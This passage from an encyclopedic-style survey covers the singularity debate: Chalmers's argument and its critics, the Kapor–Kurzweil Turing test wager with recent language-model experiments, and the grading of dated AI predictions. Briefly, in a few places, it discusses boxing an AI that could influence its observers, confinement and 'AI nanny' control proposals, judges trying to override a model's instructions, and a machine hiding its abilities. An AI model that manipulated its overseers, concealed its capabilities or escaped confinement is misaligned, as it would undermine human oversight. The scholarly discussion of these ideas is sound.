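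Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. If the brain is a machine and engineers will be able to emulate it, they will be able to build AI. And if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Neither argument requires a machine to understand or feel anything, because Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour. He therefore set aside Searle's objection, which he took to be about the inner life of machines, and treated Dreyfus's as more relevant because Dreyfus doubted what machines could do.

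For the second premise, Chalmers relied on an "extendible method", his term for a way of building AI that engineers can improve to get a better result. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't use it to have cleverer children at will. Learning algorithms probably are. Chalmers's clearest argument that AI is possible relies on brain emulation, which is the method least likely to lead to greater intelligence. He recognised that it is a doubtful case, because a perfect copy of a human brain has only human intelligence, although it might run faster.

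The third premise applies the second repeatedly, with each machine designing a better one, as in Good's argument. Chalmers saw that this isn't enough, because machines can keep improving forever without passing some limit. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, then after fifty generations the machines will be about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, capability will never rise more than about 21 per cent.

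Chalmers therefore needed a premise he called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by observing that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person was modest, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person designed nothing similar.

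Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles according to how they would affect the argument.

| Obstacle | Example | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has an upper limit, or each improvement brings a smaller one | A premise is false |
| Correlation | Machines get better at designing machines but not at the other abilities people care about | The explosion happens but matters less |
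| Motivational defeater | People or machines choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so | The premises can be true, but the outcome does not follow |
| Situational defeater | War, disaster or a shortage of resources interrupts the work | The premises can be true, but the outcome does not follow |

Only the last two are defeaters, which Chalmers defined as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Joy's relinquishment is a motivational defeater. So someone can accept Chalmers's whole argument and still think, as Joy did, that people can and should prevent the outcome.

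Chalmers spent much of the paper on how to make the outcome good. He considered building AI inside a simulated world cut off from ours, so that people could study it before deciding whether to let it out. But a system that passes no information to its observers is useless to them, and a clever enough system might use any information it does pass to influence them. Vinge had raised the same problem with his example of the prisoner. Chalmers also asked whether more intelligent machines would automatically be more moral. They might be if Immanuel Kant was right that reason itself leads to morality, but if David Hume was right that reason only serves whatever goals one already has, builders would have to choose the goals carefully.

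### The commentators of 2012

The Journal of Consciousness Studies, which had published the paper, printed a large collection of commentaries on it in 2012, along with a reply from Chalmers. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in his evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, every creature able to ask how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did. The fact that evolution produced people is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. They thought other evidence could help, such as abilities that evolved several times independently, since this bias does not explain most of them.

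The computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of simulated minds ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see a thousand years of its history pass in one year. Its members would notice nothing unusual, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. So faster computers could produce something that looks like a singularity from outside without making anyone more intelligent.

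Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher on complex systems, made an objection similar to Brooks's. He argued that intelligence develops through acting in the world, so a program confined to a computer could not become superintelligent by thinking alone. The objection applies more to a machine that learns in isolation than to one with access to laboratories and people.

Some commentators focused on how to control AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed using methods from computer security to confine a dangerous AI, such as restricting it to answers too simple to carry a hidden message. Goertzel suggested a moderately superhuman "AI nanny" that would watch over humanity and delay the singularity until people understood it better. Its builders would first have to solve much of the control problem, since a badly designed nanny could stop anyone from correcting it.

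Hanson agreed that minds far more capable than today's would probably exist within centuries, but he thought this followed from ordinary historical trends and needed no special argument. He also considered the conflict with machines familiar, since every generation gives way to descendants whose values it can't control. The comparison holds if the change is slow, but children normally share most of their parents' nature and take decades to replace them, and neither is certain for machines.

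### Thorstad on the growth premises

Chalmers's premises about growth have since received closer criticism than his claim that AI is possible. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not supplied strong enough evidence for it. The comparison between Turing and an average person shows at most that intelligence mattered greatly at one moment, when important ideas had yet to be discovered, and not that the next increase will matter as much.

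Thorstad gave several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- Progress in one part of a system often has to wait for a slower part.
- Computing needs energy, materials and factories, and physics limits how far chips can improve.
- Exponentially growing amounts of computing have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

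For the first of these he relied on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of chips took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against a runaway than it seems, because chip density doubled roughly 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. In Yudkowsky's scenario, where computers do the research, the amount needed would have to double each time to prevent a runaway. The true increase may be larger than 15 per cent, since the researchers of 2014 also had far better tools, but it would have to be much larger to prevent a runaway.

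The last reason is more damaging because Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that twice the computing does twice the research. If performance instead rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, as in Vinge's own "Murphy's Counterpoint", faster machines may produce only slightly better designs.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, answers this kind of objection by treating diminishing returns as something to measure. When AI systems do all the research on AI software, progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research effort makes the software more than twice as good. Eth and Davidson judged from past gains in the efficiency of AI programs that this condition may well hold, although their estimates were very uncertain. Those gains came while researchers had more computing power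 for experiments every year, so if a lack of it would hold back automated researchers, the past figures make an explosion look more likely than it is.

So Thorstad has shown that the third premise needs much better evidence than Chalmers gave it, but not that the premise is false. His criticism also doesn't address much of the safety question, because a machine somewhat more capable than people, copied many times, could be dangerous even if nobody built anything far beyond it.

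### The singularity as religion

Many critics thought the whole movement was religious. Zorpette introduced IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue with *Waiting for the Rapture*. He recalled the nickname "the rapture of the geeks" and connected the singularity with an ancient wish to escape death. Horgan called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, and Dreyfus later made a similar charge.

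The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison with Jewish and Christian apocalypse most fully in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that Moravec and Kurzweil treat knowledge and machine life as good, and ignorance and the decaying body as bad. Geraci, who had spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, also thought that apocalyptic promises brought robotics research prestige and public support. His account helps explain why books about exponential trends found such a large audience, and why Kurzweil's readers cared so much about uploading.

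The comparison fits some participants much better than others. Joy expected no salvation from the machines and wanted to stop them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped for a wonderful future but thought carelessness would probably lead to extinction. Chalmers promises nothing until he turns to uploading, and readers can assess his premises whether or not they want to live forever.

A religious motive would count against the forecasts if it had distorted them, and researchers can check for that. Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives, when it could still save them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of this pattern. They did find that many forecasters put human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, regardless of when they wrote. This is a good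 reason to distrust the dates, but a shared habit of guessing explains it just as well as a hope of immortality does.

Sceptics could have motives too. The Asilomar panel's members had careers in AI and an interest in calming the public, and Hofstadter said openly that he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". None of this is evidence about whether intelligence can improve itself or whether a machine can keep to the goals its builders intended. Someone who rejected the hope of eternal life would still need to answer Joy's questions about replication and Chalmers's questions about growth.

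## The Kapor and Kurzweil wager on the Turing test

Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor agreed on what would prove one of them wrong, which most people in the singularity debate never did. Kapor had founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In 2002 he predicted that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test", and Kurzweil bet against him. *Bet 1* (2002), their page on the Long Bets website, lists stakes of 20,000 dollars. Wired explained when the site opened that Long Bets treats all stakes as charitable donations, so the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, this was the site's largest wager until Warren Buffett made one about hedge funds.

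In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He suggested five minutes of questioning and predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine. He did not specify how skilled the judges should be.

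### Twenty-four hours of interviews

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled in the details after consulting Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Each man has a seat, which he can give to someone else, and the two members choose a third whose views lie between theirs. The committee appoints three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. A trial then has three steps:

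1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine.
3. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two judges must take it for a human, and its median rank (the middle of its three ranks) must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the people.

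A computer can meet the verdict condition but fail the ranking condition. This could happen if two judges mistook Carl, an awkward conversationalist, for the machine, while the third identified the computer.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bill | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer has fooled two judges, but it fails because its median rank is higher only than Carl's. The ranking condition stops a machine from winning just because one person made a bad impression. The computer can also rank well but fail on the verdicts if judges may call several candidates machines. A suspicious judge might call the computer, Bill and Carl all machines, yet find the computer the most convincing of the three.

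A session consists of at least three trials, and the general rules leave open how many of them the computer must pass. A program that fools each judge with a probability of one third has a 26 per cent chance of fooling at least two of the three judges in a single trial, but a 59 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of three trials. The committee would have to settle the number in its detailed procedures.

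### Why the two men wanted a hard test

Both men had reasons to prefer a long test with carefully chosen judges. Kapor expected a clever judge to expose the machine by asking about human experience. Kurzweil wanted a pass to prove human-level intelligence, and he thought no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test.

Easier tests could not support that conclusion. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, rewarded the most convincing program each year even if it fooled nobody. In the early years, each program needed to discuss only one topic. The first winner's topic was whimsical conversation, so a judge could mistake an irrelevant answer for a joke.

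In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33 per cent of the judges in five-minute conversations, as The Daily Dot reported. The organisers treated Turing's forecast of a 70 per cent success rate as a pass mark. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its clumsy English and ignorance. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it. He didn't claim victory, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

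### Kapor on what books leave out

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show Jeopardy, because both depend on recalling facts. But he expected it to fail against "a smart judge bent on exposing it" in a conversation that could turn to anything in human life. He argued that people have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, feel emotions that shape what they can think, and reflect on themselves, and that computers lack all of this.

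Kapor's most original objection concerned how the machine would learn. Kurzweil planned to have it read books and other printed matter. Kapor answered that people learn mainly from experience and that most of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can't put it into words. A machine therefore couldn't acquire that knowledge by reading.

This is close to Dreyfus's view of know-how, but it's a weaker objection when the machine only has to exchange text messages. If people can't put into words how they ride a bicycle, the human competitors can't use that knowledge in a text interview to prove they're human. Kapor could reply that tacit knowledge also shows indirectly. Someone who has carried shopping can judge whether a person with a bag in each hand could open a particular door, even if no book describes the situation. So the wager tests whether a machine can make such judgements well enough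 to talk about them.

Kapor also doubted that the brain is a computer in the sense Kurzweil needed. He pointed out that scientists had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected people to abandon the computer metaphor too. Hormones regulate emotion, and emotion affects thought, so a copy of the brain's signalling might leave out something essential. Kapor admitted that nobody knew whether it would, but he objected that Kurzweil had simply assumed it would not.

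### Kurzweil on hardware, brain models and emotion

In his half of *Bet 1*, Kurzweil relied on the argument of his earlier essays, with some new figures. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach his estimate of the brain's capacity before 2020. He counted two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions as already reverse engineered, and he expected brain-scanning nanobots by 2027. He also reduced his estimate of the useful information in the genome to 23 million bytes.

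Kurzweil thought that responding properly to emotion was the most complex thing people do and was central to the test. But he regarded it as an ability of the brain like any other, so he thought engineers could copy it.

In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have real or virtual bodies and could learn by interacting with people directly and by watching them online. He noted that a machine's task is harder than a person's, because it has to invent a life story and defend it for two hours, while the people can describe their own lives. He concluded that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass for human.

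Having to keep up a false history makes the test harder for the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine has to be more intelligent than people in general. An undercover police officer does the same, and this requires preparation and a good memory more than exceptional intelligence. The rules also allow the human competitors to lie about their lives, so a judge can't assume that a person's story will be consistent.

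### Language models as contestants

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the most careful experiments, which they began at the University of California, San Diego. In their earlier tests, each judge talked to one partner for a few minutes and then decided whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that judges took OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best instructions, and real people in 66 per cent. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people.

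Jones and Bergen (2025) then adopted Turing's original arrangement in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the person. They gave judges five minutes. The model did best when instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With these instructions, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games.

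The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), analyses 1,023 of these games and adds an experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. The participants were students in one of the five-minute studies and paid volunteers recruited online in the other two studies. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the machine over the person. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

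| Machine | 5 minutes, students | 5 minutes, online volunteers | 15 minutes, online volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa 3.1, with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa 3.1, no persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent, a standard that is easier to meet with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without a persona met it among the online volunteers, although it won only 32 of 76 games. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much stronger, because judges picked it as the human over real people far more often than chance would explain.

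The longer games don't clearly show whether extra time helps the judges. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the 76 and 59 per cent scores come from two different models. Only Meta's LLaMa 3.1 was tested with the same persona and a similar group of volunteers at both game lengths. Its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In the five-minute studies, though, judges who talked for longer did significantly better against LLaMa.

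Longer conversations can also tire people. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had participants read pairs of online discussions, one written by people and one by a language model, and pick the human one. They did best with discussions of eight posts and were close to chance with sixteen, possibly because they lost concentration. Participants couldn't ask questions, so this is weak evidence about interviews, but a judge in the wager has to stay alert for eight hours of them.

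Machines have done worse in other experiments. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a test by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten WhatsApp conversations, each lasting about seven minutes. The paper calls for longer tests, and its own version gives participants a quiz beforehand and a bonus payment. Ten conversations are too few to measure a success rate accurately, but the contrast with GPT-4.5's results suggests that performance depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

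The broadest comparison so far is Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026). It involved 37 AI systems, 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests, on tasks ranging from conversation and word association to estimating colours. The wager uses only text, so only part of this work is relevant to it.

### What the wager still requires

None of these experiments meets the wager's conditions. The fifteen-minute experiment comes closest, but it differs in nearly every respect.

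| Feature | The wager | Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Fifteen minutes with two candidates at once |
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Paid volunteers |
| Decision | A verdict on every candidate and a ranking | Which of the two is human |
| Standard | Two of three judges fooled, and a high enough median rank | Score not significantly below 50 per cent |
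| Organisers | A committee on which both bettors have a seat | The researchers |

A model could probably keep an entire two-hour interview in memory. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, the interview would run to about 180 messages. At the experiments' limit of 300 characters per message, that is under 10,000 words, and current models can process far more text than that at once. The extra time would help judges more by letting them return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

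The choice of judges may matter more. In the five-minute studies, 61 per cent of games included small talk, which did little to expose the machines. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore them. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether better judges happened to use them. In their 2023 study, people who knew more about language models or had played more games did better, but in the later studies knowing about the models gave no consistent benefit. A committee that wanted demanding judges could let them practise first, though nobody has yet tested the best models against judges who have done so.

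The committee would also have to decide what instructions the computer may receive. Models did much worse without a persona, and Bergen said in a statement from UC San Diego that they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The wager's rules don't obviously forbid a persona, since they define a computer as any non-biological intelligence, including its software, and allow invented histories. Someone might still object that the person who wrote the instructions supplied part of the intelligence.

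The judges and human competitors must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read literally, this could exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work, so the definition may need changing before anyone can hold the test. Kapor and Kurzweil can amend a rule that proves unfair or impossible to apply.

The Long Bets page shows no result or test session date, and there is no sign that Kapor, Kurzweil or Long Bets has accepted the recent experiments as settling the wager. Kurzweil or any committee member can call an early session by raising the money for it. Otherwise, the rules provide for a final session in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

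Many forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 people have since given a combined estimate of 85 per cent that an AI will pass in time. Their median date for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which suggests that they thought the wager's rules were less demanding.

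### What a pass would show

Kurzweil holds that passing the test would establish that a machine has human-level intelligence. The short experiments don't justify this conclusion. Judges picked ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, some of them because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a candidate fits the judge's idea of a person, which would explain how a machine could outscore real people.

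Kurzweil requires a competent judge in order to exclude such results. In two hours, a good judge can find out whether a candidate can learn the rules of an invented game, follow a long argument and notice its own mistakes. A machine that did all this as well as the human participants would have shown general ability in tasks that can be done through text, though it might still lack physical skills such as cooking.

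A pass would be strong evidence against Kapor's claim that a machine needs human experience to talk about it convincingly. The five-minute results already count against it, because questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective at exposing the machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can imitate the answers because people have written so much about these feelings. But Kapor had in mind a clever judge who keeps asking, and most of these judges asked little more than a stranger would in a chat.

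A pass would support Kurzweil's expectation that machines could educate themselves by reading, which is the part of his plan that Kapor attacked. It would give less support to his plan to copy the brain, since the models in these experiments learned mostly from text.

Searle held that passing the test would show nothing about understanding, because the test measures only behaviour. Kurzweil agreed that it does not directly test for consciousness. He forecast that people would treat a machine as conscious if it passed, but he called this a political prediction rather than a philosophical position.

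Kapor could win because a machine knows too much, or answers too quickly and too well, rather than because it is too limited. In the five-minute games, one of the most reliable grounds for a correct verdict was that the person didn't know something any AI would know. To avoid losing this way, a machine would have to learn to hide what it can do.

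## How the dated predictions have turned out

Most forecasts in the singularity debate had no rules like the wager's for deciding whether they came true, so careful graders can reach very different totals of correct predictions.

### Grading a single prediction

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. He predicted that by 2009 people would create most text with dictation software, though they would still use keyboards. He also predicted that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists had been.

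On a strict reading, Kurzweil was wrong to predict that most text would be dictated by 2009. People still typed most of what they wrote that year, and a good transcriptionist made fewer mistakes than the software. A lenient grader could point out that keyboards were still in use, as Kurzweil had said, and that dictation apps for phones became popular as soon as they appeared in late 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked the prediction "partially correct" but admitted that the apps did not produce the majority of text.

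The score also depends on how a grader counts a prediction with several parts.

| Method | Score for the dictation prediction |
|---|---|
| One prediction, wrong if its main claim is wrong | 0 out of 1 |
| One prediction, with half marks for being partly right | 0.5 out of 1 |
| Three separate statements | 1 out of 3 |

Over a long list of predictions, the strictness of the grading greatly affects the score. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 per cent on a set of forecasts for which a more generous grader had given him over 50 per cent.

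Some predictions are too vague to grade. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 an issue about work would be complicated because most jobs would consist partly of "the employee's own learning and skill acquisition". A reader quoted in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* could not tell what Kurzweil meant and wondered whether the prediction was about telling useful work from shirking.

Easy predictions can also raise a total. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be in use for long journeys by 2009, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer grader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* counted these as two predictions and marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two, but his correct prediction was only that ordinary roads would not disappear in ten years. Another commenter noted that somebody could make a thousand predictions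 about computer speed, one for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and almost certainly all of them would come true or all would fail.

### Kurzweil's own count

In October 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 per cent by adding the first two groups. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of 108 predictions, in which he found 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a combined 94 per cent.

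Many of the grades Kurzweil gave his own predictions rest on generous readings. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and in jewellery such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, and he cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction of glasses that project images onto the retina, because some army units and a few customers had them. He defended "Cables are disappearing" by pointing out that he had not said they would be gone.

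Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two. He argued that this was fair because his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. In a film he was making at the time, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins the bet, but a computer passes in 2033. Kurzweil asked whose vision of the future would then have been right.

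This works as an answer to somebody who says that machines will never pass, but it does little to defend a dated forecast. Kurzweil started studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, so by his own standard a few years matter. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he dismissed the delay as a matter of a few years because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. At the end of 2010 the fastest computer had about an eighth of that speed.

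Kurzweil also complained that critics picked out his failures. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. The complaint was fair, and the remedy is to have other people grade the whole list or a random sample of it.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University organised such a test. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to rate them. Eighteen people offered to help and nine took part. Each got the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide.

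Under the grading rules in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, a prediction counted as true if it came true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years. Graders were not to mark down predictions for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" would have earned full marks. But they were not to give him the benefit of the doubt when his wording was ambiguous. They had to ask whether someone who read the statement in 1999 could have used it to make better plans.

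*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) lists the nine volunteers' 531 assessments as 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. One volunteer graded every statement and so supplied almost a third of the assessments, but the result hardly changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight. A separate group on Youtopia, a website for volunteers, graded more harshly, but its members chose which statements to grade, so their result is less reliable.

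In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded every statement. The percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The table combines true with weakly true and false with weakly false. The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| | Kurzweil on 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers on 2009 | Youtopia on 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers on 2019 |
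|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 147 | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Assessments | 147 | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| True or nearly true | 86% | 43% | 30% | 24% |
| False or nearly false | 2% | 46% | 57% | 67% |
| Partly true or undecided | 12% | 11% | 13% | 10% |

All the volunteers agreed that five of the statements about 2019 were false. These were about virtual reality, and included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and an artificial sense of touch that would convince anyone. The five errors were closely related, because Kurzweil was wrong about one group of technologies and had described its uses at length. The volunteers gave their highest mark to his statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. They gave almost as high a mark to his forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically everything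 they did, which was a much less obvious prediction in 1999.

Chance events can also change how a prediction is graded. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. This was false in 2019 but became true for a while in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, which played no part in his reasoning.

### Why the totals for 2009 disagree

Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did. Little of the gap comes from how the two counts divided the text into predictions. Armstrong's list has 25 more statements than Kurzweil's, but even if all 25 were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74 per cent of the 172. Kurzweil's lenient category also explains little, because he counted 78 per cent of his predictions as fully correct. Leaving out the undecided assessments raises the volunteers' figure only to 48 per cent.

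Most of the gap must therefore come from how the graders understood the words and what they knew about the technology of the time. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" once anyone can buy it, whereas most people mean that they would not be surprised to see it. The volunteers may also have missed some real products. Kurzweil gave a photograph or a link for many of his claims, and a volunteer who had never heard of retinal displays would have marked the prediction about them false. Armstrong's study could have tested this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again, but it did not.

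The volunteers' figures are a better guide than Kurzweil's self-assessment to how far his later dates can be trusted, because the volunteers had no stake in his reputation and a forecast is useful only if people other than its author can understand it. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the score for 2009 impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific. They were much less impressed by his self-assessment, which suggested to them that he does not learn well from feedback. They advised paying more attention to his model of exponential trends than to his personal judgement.

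The figure of 43 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how other forecasters would have done. One commenter proposed comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed psychic powers and published a book of predictions in 1998. McMoneagle expected the average computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, but new ones commonly had at least ten times as much. Extending the existing trend would have given a better estimate, which supports the advice to rely on Kurzweil's trends.

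### Brooks's predictions since 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He predicted that some developments would happen by a certain year and that many more would happen no earlier than a certain year. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

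Brooks (2026) concluded in his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic. In a further review that summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he graded seven predictions early and counted 19 that were still open.

| Prediction | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023; doubtful |
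| Robot taxis pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major American city | Not before 2032 | Wrong on an ordinary reading |
| A more restricted robot taxi service operates in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Electric cars reach 30 per cent of American car sales | Not before 2027 | Almost certainly right; under 8.5 per cent in 2025 |
| Companies sell a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context | 2025 | Wrong, according to Brooks |
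| Tourists fly to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |

Brooks is proud of having predicted the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning, which he takes to be language models. He wrote in 2018 that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the main method behind language models, had appeared in June 2017. But he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be, and a year before he counted the prediction as correct, he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI. Language models are also very large deep learning systems, so on a strict reading they are not beyond deep learning.

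Brooks's clearest miss concerns driverless taxis. By January 2025 Waymo was offering San Franciscans a service that, in his words, "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He does not count this as a miss, because people in a control centre still help the cars when they get stuck. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". The cars do rely on that help, as an extended power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions.

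Still, Brooks's defence is much like Kurzweil's "essentially correct". Both men saved a prediction by appealing to what they had meant, and passengers in San Francisco were riding in cars with nobody in the driver's seat eight years before Brooks thought it possible. Brooks was stricter with himself about the prediction on fifty cities. He decided to count services with remote helpers, which makes the prediction easier to refute. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have to go from ten to fifty in 2027 to prove him wrong.

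Brooks may have graded his prediction about conversation too harshly. In 2018 he expected that by 2025 companies would be selling an agent that could hold a long conversation without repeating itself and remember its context. Chatbots could converse fluently well before then, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT some memory of earlier conversations. Brooks wants something closer to a person's memory of events, but a lenient grader could count the prediction as correct.

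Predictions of the form "no earlier than" are also safer than the ones Kurzweil made, because they are correct even if the event never happens. Six of the seven predictions that Brooks graded in the summer have this form. For example, he predicted that a robot able to help an old person out of bed and into the shower would arrive no earlier than 2028, which will be correct even if nobody ever builds one. The seventh prediction, about flights to the edge of space, required something to happen, and it failed. One of the two companies in the business had not flown since 2024, and the other had suspended its tourist flights to work on a Moon lander.

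Brooks's cautious predictions in 2018 were still informative, because they contradicted what the industry was promising. He collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly made by executives around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he found that none had come true. They give his record a point of comparison that Kurzweil's lacks, although Brooks chose and graded both his own predictions and the industry's.

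Sceptics can grade their own predictions as generously as enthusiasts do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises claims about AI, reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 had been correct, or 94 per cent, the same as Kurzweil's first count.

### Dreyfus and Searle as forecasters

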